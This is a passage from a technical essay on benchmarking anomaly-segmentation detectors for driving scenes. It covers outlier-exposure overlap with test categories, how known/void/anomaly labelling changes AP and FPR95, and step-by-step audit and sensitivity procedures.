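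They also found that outliers can help with anomalies that look nothing like them. Training a house-number classifier with ordinary photographs as outliers cut its FPR95 on icons such as emojis from 11.4 to 0.3 percent. This is good evidence that outlier exposure can teach a classifier something more general than a list of objects. But house numbers are an easy case, because they differ from most other pictures far more than a street differs from a field with a cow in it.

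*A Metacognitive Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection for Segmentation* (2023) avoids outside images by making its outliers from Cityscapes. It uses 500 training images in which 12 randomly chosen classes remain known and the others serve as outliers. This removes any overlap with COCO, and the outliers appear in their natural surroundings. But the network learns to treat some ordinary street objects as unknown, which could cause false alarms.

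Others generate artificial outliers. In the 2018 experiments, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with generated outliers had an average AP of 59.0, compared with 88.5 after further training on real ones. But real images with familiar objects are not always the better choice. In *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (2023), which uses a small and fast segmentation network, performance dropped when a hybrid training method used real outlier images. The paper attributes this to the network's limited capacity.

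Shoeb and colleagues wrote in 2025 that little research had examined how the selection of outliers affects road anomaly detection. A direct test would take three copies of the same Cityscapes network and train them with equal numbers of outlier images:

- one with all of the filtered COCO categories
- one without COCO's ten animal categories
- one without ten other categories, chosen at random

The third copy, with ten random categories removed, is necessary because removing any ten categories reduces variety. If the copy without animals loses much more AP on animal images than this one does, the difference measures the effect of category overlap. If the two lose about the same, the network has mostly learned a general idea of an object from the outliers. Several random removals would be better than one, since the result could depend on which categories are removed. The test should also remove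 whole images that contain an animal, even when another object is the main subject.

### Arguments for and against outlier data

The usual defence of training on outlier images is that they teach a network what objects in general look like, which Shoeb and colleagues call a broad notion of "objectness". The improvements on crates, tyres and emojis support this defence. The rules also allow outlier data. Chan and colleagues recommend a network trained on Cityscapes but let participants choose their own training data, and they accept as outliers any data whose labels differ in meaning from the Cityscapes training classes.

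A car maker that wants its cars to avoid hitting cows would also have good reason to train on photographs of cows, just as it makes sense to train a pedestrian detector on photographs of pedestrians. For that purpose, overlap between training and test categories is good preparation.

Shoeb and colleagues ask whether outliers are still out-of-distribution once a model has trained on them, and warn that a detector may overfit to the examples it has seen. Blum and colleagues explained in 2019 that if both the normal data and the kinds of anomaly are available for training, a benchmark cannot distinguish a general anomaly detector from a classifier that has learned to separate those two groups. They therefore kept most of their test labels hidden and planned to run submitted detectors on later editions of Fishyscapes Web, with objects collected after submission.

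In experiments by Shoeb and colleagues, outlier training also lowered accuracy on the known classes, by about 2 points for maximized entropy and 2.5 points for RbA. UEM avoids this loss by putting the outlier training in a separate module that leaves the original network unchanged.

The objection is convincing for claims about unknown objects but much less so for claims about safety. An AP of 92.2 on animals is evidence that a detector finds animals in street photographs, whether or not it trained on them, but it tells us little about whether the detector would find a fallen wardrobe. The detector's AP of 51.6 on other objects is a better indication of that than its overall score of 85.5, though it comes from too few images to be conclusive.

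### How to audit a reported score

Checking for overlap requires the detector's training description, its list of outlier categories and a list of the objects in the test set. Someone with access to the images can do all the steps below, and a reader with only the paper can do most of the first five.

1. List every set of images that influenced the detector, including those used for pretraining, for tuning and for any added model such as SAM.
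2. Check how the developers filtered the outlier images. Look at a random sample for known objects without labels, and find out whether the outlier loss covers whole photographs or only the labelled objects.
3. Match each kind of test anomaly with the outlier categories. Use "same kind", "similar kind" and "no match", so that a deer does not count as completely new to a detector trained on cows.
4. Report the share of test objects and of anomaly pixels in each of these groups. A few large cows can dominate the pixels even if most of the objects are cones.
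5. Compare the sources and the editing. Search for near-identical photographs, especially if both sets come from the web, and note whether the developers and the benchmark maker both used pasted objects.
6. Compute AP, FPR95 and component F1 for each group, along with the number of images, the share of anomaly pixels and the object sizes. Use the same known pixels for every group where possible.
7. Run the same network and the same scoring formula without outlier training. If computing time allows, also retrain it without the matching categories and with an equally large random removal.

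In step 6, the evaluator should label anomalies from the other groups as void rather than known. Otherwise, correctly flagging a cow counts as a false positive when the test covers only cones.

The table applies the main questions to two published results.

| Question | Maximized entropy on Fishyscapes Static | PixOOD on LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier images | filtered COCO | none |
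| Test categories found among the outliers | 12 of 12 | none |
| Pasted objects in both training and test | no, training uses whole images | no, the test images are real |
| Pretraining on other images | starting network trained on Cityscapes; earlier training needs checking | DINOv2, very likely with similar objects |
| Same network and score without outlier training | AP 28 instead of 81, on 30 validation images | not applicable |

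## Measuring how label choices change the scores

A detector's score depends on the test labels even when its training outliers don't overlap with the test anomalies. The direct way to measure this dependence is to keep the detector's output fixed, relabel one group of objects and recompute the score.

### Café furniture under three labels

Suppose a test set has 1,000,000 scored pixels, of which 10,000 are anomalies. At a threshold of 0.5, detector A catches 9,500 of them and raises 19,800 false alarms. Of these false alarms, 15,000 fall on chairs, tables and parasols outside cafés. The annotators labelled this group, which covers 20,000 pixels, as known. The table shows how the scores change if they label it differently.

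| Label of the furniture | Anomaly pixels caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| known | 9,500 of 10,000 | 19,800 of 990,000 | 32.4% | 95.0% | 2.0% |
| void | 9,500 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 970,000 | 66.4% | 95.0% | 0.49% |
| anomaly | 24,500 of 30,000 | 4,800 of 970,000 | 83.6% | 81.7% | 0.49% |

The detector's output is identical in all three rows.

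When the furniture is labelled known or void, a threshold of 0.5 gives exactly 95 percent recall, so the last column is also the FPR95. When it is labelled anomaly, 95 percent recall requires catching 28,500 anomaly pixels, 4,000 more than the detector catches at 0.5. The threshold must therefore be lower, and the FPR95 depends on the scores below 0.5. AP also depends on the full range of scores, so here is an invented set that fits the totals above.

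| Score | Original anomalies | Furniture | Other known pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and above | 6,000 | 3,000 | 800 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 3,500 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 400 | 4,000 | 25,200 |
| below 0.2 | 100 | 1,000 | 940,000 |

Treating each row as one step of the precision-recall curve gives these results:

| Label of the furniture | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| known | 49 | 2.0% |
| void | 77 | 0.49% |
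| anomaly | 78 | 3.1% |

The anomaly label gives the best AP and the worst FPR95. The threshold must fall to 0.2 for the detector to catch 95 percent of the enlarged anomaly group, and at that threshold it also flags 30,000 ordinary pixels.

Changing a group from known to void cannot lower AP, for the same reason that AP in ISSU is at least as high on the road as on the whole image. Changing it to anomaly can raise or lower AP. Detector A's AP rises because it flags most of the furniture, whereas a detector that ignored furniture would lose most of its recall.

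FPR95 is much less sensitive than precision to whether pixels are labeled known or void. The furniture makes up 2 percent of the known pixels, so its label can shift FPR95 by at most 2 percentage points, even if the detector flags all of it. Precision shifted by 34 points because there are so few anomalies that 15,000 false alarms outnumber all the correct detections.

Relabelling can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose detector B catches the same 9,500 anomaly pixels and raises 9,000 false alarms, none of them on furniture. Its precision is 51.4 percent whether the furniture is labelled known or void, which is higher than detector A's precision if the furniture is known but lower if it is void. If the furniture is labelled an anomaly, detector B's recall drops to 31.7 percent.

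### The floor of AP

A random score's AP is about the anomaly share of the scored pixels, because at any threshold the pixels it flags are a random sample of them:

floor = anomaly pixels / (anomaly pixels + known pixels)

Blum and colleagues include a random score in their results, with an AP of 0.3 on Fishyscapes LostAndFound and 2.5 on Fishyscapes Static. Its FPR95 is 95 percent on both, because a random score has to flag 95 percent of all pixels to catch 95 percent of the anomalous ones.

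The next table shows the floors calculated from the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues publish, and how they would change if all void pixels had a different label.

| Test set | Floor with the published labels (%) | All void made known (%) | All void made anomaly (%) | Void pixels per anomaly pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 17.8 | 0.3 |
| BDD-Anomaly | 1.0 | 0.8 | 18.7 | about 20 |
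| Fishyscapes LostAndFound, validation | 0.3 | 0.2 | 18.9 | about 80 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.3 | 0.1 | not meaningful | about 500 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 0.8 | 0.1 | not meaningful | about 700 |

The two road-only sets have no entry in the fourth column because nearly all of their void area lies off the road, and it would be unreasonable to label every building an obstacle. The last column roughly indicates how much the void rule could matter. RoadAnomaly21 has little void, so the rule can have little effect there, but in Fishyscapes LostAndFound, relabelling a small part of the void as anomaly could add more pixels than all the hazards cover.

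Comparing raw AP across datasets, or across two versions of the labels, can be misleading. An ensemble of networks that Chan and colleagues tested has an AP of 17.7 on RoadAnomaly21. ODIN, a refinement of the simple probability score, has an AP of 15.5 on the validation images of Fishyscapes LostAndFound. The ensemble's AP is higher, but it is only about 3 points above chance, while ODIN's is more than 50 times chance.

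Subtracting the floor does not solve the problem, because the anomaly share affects precision at every threshold. With recall r, false positive rate f and anomaly share π:

precision = r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π))

In the café example, labelling the furniture as an anomaly raises the anomaly share π from 1 to 3 percent. With the same recall and false positive rate but a share of 1 percent, precision would be 62.5 percent instead of 83.6, so about 21 points of the precision come from the larger share. At equal shares, precision is slightly lower than the 66.4 percent obtained with the furniture labelled void.

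An evaluator can use the formula to recompute precision for two label versions at the same anomaly share. This removes the effect of the share, but not the effect of which objects count as anomalies. FPR95 does not depend on the anomaly share, so it needs no correction for it, but it still depends on which pixels count as known.

### A ranking that reverses between test sets

In the 2021 results of Chan and colleagues, the order of SynBoost and maximized entropy depends on the test set.

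| Test set | Scored area | Mean anomaly size (% of image) | AP, SynBoost | AP, maximized entropy | Component F1, SynBoost | Component F1, maximized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound, validation | whole image | 0.13 | 64.9 | 44.3 | 38.0 | 30.0 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | whole image | 4.12 | 56.4 | 85.5 | 11.5 | 34.5 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | road | 0.08 | 81.8 | 77.9 | 53.0 | 55.0 |
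| RoadObstacle21 | road | 0.10 | 70.3 | 85.1 | 40.4 | 54.2 |

SynBoost has the higher AP on both sets made from the LostAndFound recordings, and maximized entropy has the higher AP on the other two. This order reverses even between the two road-only sets, which have nearly the same labelling rule, the same share of hazard pixels and hazards of about the same size. The reversal in the top two rows may therefore not be due to the labels, even though those two sets have different rules for unknown objects that are not road hazards.

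On RoadAnomaly21, the void label doesn't account for maximized entropy's lead over SynBoost. At the threshold for 95 percent recall, maximized entropy has a precision of about 52 percent and SynBoost about 21 percent. If all void pixels were relabeled as known, and maximized entropy had flagged every one of them while SynBoost had flagged none, maximized entropy's precision would drop to about 45 percent, still more than twice SynBoost's. Relabeling rickshaws and tractors wouldn't change the order either, since maximized entropy leads on animals, vehicles and other objects separately. Fishyscapes LostAndFound has far too much void for a similar check.

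Object size may contribute to the reversal between the two whole-image sets, since the average anomaly in RoadAnomaly21 covers about 30 times as much of the image as in the other set. But large objects dominating the pixel count cannot be the only cause, because the component F1 reverses as well. Object size is almost the same across the road-only sets, so it explains little of the reversal there. That reversal is also weaker, with maximized entropy slightly ahead on component F1 even on LostAndFound-NoKnown.

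Scenery is a better candidate explanation. Chan and colleagues report RoadObstacle21 results separately for seven kinds of road. Maximized entropy leads SynBoost by 31 AP points on a cracked road surrounded by snow, by 14 on grey asphalt and by almost nothing on wet roads reflecting the sun. Grey asphalt is presumably the surface most like the LostAndFound streets, and SynBoost trails there too, so unusual surfaces seem to explain only part of the gap.

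The remaining possible explanation is the wider difference in domain, meaning the camera, the light and the place. LostAndFound used the same camera setup as Cityscapes, while Shoeb and colleagues describe RoadObstacle21 as a significant shift away from Cityscapes. Cen, Jiang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Consensus Synergizes with Memory* that methods that redraw the scene, such as SynBoost, can suffer from artefacts and changes of style in the new image. Maximized entropy, by contrast, was trained on photographs from many sources. This explanation fits the AP results on all four sets, but no experiment has varied the camera alone.

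The choice of images within one source also affects the scores. Cen and colleagues list SynBoost with an AP of 43.2 on the 275 hidden test images of Fishyscapes LostAndFound. On the 100 public validation images, its AP was 64.9. Both sets share a labelling policy and come from the same recordings, yet AP differs by 22 points, about as much as SynBoost's lead over maximized entropy on the validation images. A 20-point difference between two sets with different policies is therefore weak evidence that the policy caused it.

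### The nearest things to a controlled test

No published study seems to keep the images and detectors fixed while relabeling only the disputed objects. A few come close, but each either relabels far more than the disputed objects or changes something besides the labels.

De Martino and colleagues tested two versions of PixOOD on LostAndFound, one using image features from DINOv2 and the other using features from its successor, DINOv3. They scored each version once on the road only and once with all the ignore labels removed, which counts the unlabelled area as known.

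| Version | AP, road only | AP, full frame | FPR95, road only | FPR95, full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.46 | 0.20 | 1.81 | 70.49 |
| DINOv3 | 78.86 | 0.31 | 14.61 | 62.11 |

The images, hazards and detector outputs are the same under both protocols. DINOv2 is clearly better on the road and slightly worse on the full frame. The full-frame floor is only about 0.1, so both versions are barely better than chance by AP.

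The hazard pixels do not change, so neither does the threshold for 95 percent recall. Combining the two false positive rates with the published pixel shares gives a false positive rate off the road of roughly 83 percent for DINOv2 and 71 percent for DINOv3, so a threshold that works well on the road flags most of the rest of the image.

De Martino and colleagues chose LostAndFound because they regard it as completely annotated, but it has no labels for the surroundings of the road. Removing the ignore labels therefore seems to make everything unlabelled "known" by default, including houses, bins on the pavement and the recording car's bonnet. False alarms on houses are real errors, but those on bins would be correct detections under the class-definition rule, and the published figures don't separate the two. Since bins and similar objects cover much less area than houses and trees, correcting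 their labels would probably still leave the result poor.

This test also casts doubt on a more recent comparison, in which Mu and colleagues list their detector at an AP of 77.81 on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, behind PixOOD at 93.55. If PixOOD flags most of the area off the road, it could hardly reach 93.55 on a set that scores buildings and parked cars. The PixOOD figure probably covers only the road, or comes from a version that behaves very differently off the road. Researchers do not all use the same protocol for Fishyscapes. Blum and colleagues designed it for the whole image, but De Martino and colleagues describe it as scored only on the road.

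**Rescoring the same images on the road only.** For *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, the Fishyscapes organisers reran submitted detectors on the 275 test images and scored only the area labelled as road. The table compares those results with whole-image scores from Blum and colleagues, except for image resynthesis, where the whole-image scores come from Cen and colleagues.

| Detector | AP, whole image | AP, road only | FPR95, whole image | FPR95, road only |
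|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 34.3 | 59.9 | 47.4 | 73.0 |
| Void classifier | 10.3 | 4.7 | 22.1 | 41.0 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 9.8 | 41.3 | 38.5 | 30.6 |
| Image resynthesis | 5.7 | 67.0 | 48.1 | 6.0 |
| Learned embedding density | 4.3 | 71.7 | 47.2 | 6.7 |
| Softmax entropy | 2.9 | 27.5 | 44.8 | 29.4 |

Learned embedding density rises from fifth place to first, and the void classifier falls from second place to last. This comparison is much better controlled than one between Fishyscapes LostAndFound and LostAndFound-NoKnown, which contain different selections of images.

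The comparison still does not isolate the effect of removing known pixels. The void classifier's AP fell by more than half, which removing those pixels alone cannot cause, so something else must have changed. The coarse road outline may include pixels that the Fishyscapes annotators had marked as void, or it may cut off some of the hazards. The organisers may also have run a different version of the detector.

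Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk tested maximized entropy on LostAndFound with people still among the hazards. The later SegmentMeIfYouCan results use LostAndFound-NoKnown, which removes hazards that belong to known classes.

| Detector | AP, people included | AP, LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probability score | 27 | 30.1 |
| Maximized entropy | 76 | 77.9 |

Both scores rise by 2 or 3 points. A rise is expected, since recognising a child no longer counts as a miss, and a small one is plausible because the filter removed only 8 percent of the labelled components. The filter also dropped whole images and invalid annotations, so some of the gain may come from those changes rather than from removing the children and bicycles.

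Other comparisons of the two versions are harder to interpret. De Martino and colleagues scored PixOOD on all 1,203 frames and call their AP of 87.46 consistent with the published result, which Shoeb and colleagues list as 85.07 on the filtered set. De Martino and colleagues got the higher score even though they used a smaller network and a set that contains the children, so some other difference must outweigh the effect of the labels. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) also uses the unfiltered 1,203 images, so its scores for SynBoost and maximized entropy should not go in the same column as scores from LostAndFound-NoKnown.

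The simple probability score has an AP of 20.6 on the 2019 Road Anomaly set, according to Cen and colleagues, and 28.0 on its successor, RoadAnomaly21. EPFL's labels for the older set have no void value, so a distant lake that a detector flags counts as a false alarm, which could lower the score. But the two sets also differ in most of their images, and Chan and colleagues used a different segmentation network, so comparing the two scores reveals almost nothing about the effect of the void label alone.

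*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* recommends the older set only as a supplementary test, partly because of its small size and coarse labels. It could still help measure the effect of relabelling. About 32 of its photographs are also in RoadAnomaly21 with new labels, so scoring one detector on those images under both sets of labels would come close to the missing experiment. Only the benchmark's organisers could do this, because Chan and colleagues keep the new labels private.

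**Changing the minimum object size.** Before computing the component scores, Chan and colleagues discard predicted patches smaller than 500 pixels in the anomaly task and 50 pixels in the obstacle task. They based these limits on the smallest labelled objects, so the labels indirectly determine which false alarms are removed. In their published results without this filter, maximized entropy's component F1 on LostAndFound-NoKnown falls from 55.0 to 32.7 and SynBoost's from 53.0 to 47.7, which puts SynBoost ahead.

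This comparison holds the images, detector outputs and labels fixed. A benchmark maker who decides to label pigeons as anomalies would have a reason to lower the size limit, and the lower limit alone could change which detector ranks first.

### Measuring sensitivity on a new test set

Someone with access to the labels can run the missing experiment in an afternoon, since it requires no training and the detector processes each image only once.

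1. **Save the raw scores.** Keep one anomaly score per pixel, before any threshold or filter.
2. **Mark the disputed groups.** Give each group its own ID, for example caravans, bins, street lights and café furniture. Include objects that appear in the training images without a class, such as those that Nekrasov and colleagues left unscored in STU. Choose the groups from the class definitions before looking at any detector's output.
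3. **Score each group three ways.** Label it known, void and anomaly in turn, with every other group at its normal label. Record AP, FPR95, component F1 and the AP floor each time.
4. **Repeat at a fixed threshold.** Choose the threshold once, under the normal labels, and report precision and recall there for all three versions. This separates a change in the key from a change in the threshold.
5. **Try combinations.** Five groups with three labels each give 243 versions of the key, which is few enough to compute them all. For AP, if the only question is known or void, two runs are enough, because making all the groups known gives the lowest value and making them all void gives the highest.
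6. **Compare detectors version by version.** Count the versions in which each detector comes first. Two overlapping ranges don't mean that the order is uncertain, since one detector may be ahead by a few points every time.
7. **Estimate the effect of the image selection.** Draw scenes at random with replacement, compute the scores again and repeat this many times. Draw whole scenes instead of single frames if the images come from video, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

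Skipping step 4 can mix up the effect of changing the labels with the effect of changing the threshold. The default procedure of Chan and colleagues turns scores into patches at the threshold that gives the best pixel-level F1 on the test labels. In the café example, that threshold is 0.8 when the furniture is known and 0.5 when it is void. The component score would then change partly because the detector marks different patches, even on objects that nobody relabelled.

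For a void label under the normal policy, the result for detector A could read:

| Disputed group | Share of scored area if included | AP if known | AP if void | AP if anomaly | FPR95 across the three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café furniture | 2% | 49 | 77 | 78 | 0.49 to 3.1% |

The range should accompany the normal score, not replace it. Averaging the three values would give 68, which is not the score under any of the three labelling policies. The range is also not a confidence interval, because the three labels are choices, not random draws. If resampling the scenes moves AP by 20 points and relabelling the furniture moves it by 2, adding images would improve the test set more than further debate about how to label furniture. In the café example, relabelling might well have the larger effect.

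A group's range depends on the detector, so it helps to run at least one detector trained with outlier images and one trained without. A network trained with COCO images as outliers may give chairs high anomaly scores because chairs are a COCO category, while another network gives them low scores. A small range for one detector therefore doesn't show that the label choice has little effect on other detectors' scores.

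Small public validation sets are poorly suited to this measurement. RoadAnomaly21's has 10 images and 16 labelled components, so relabelling a single object changes 6 percent of the components and possibly a much larger share of the pixels. If a benchmark's labels are hidden, only the organisers can measure the range of scores properly, and they would need the submitted score maps as well as the final metrics.
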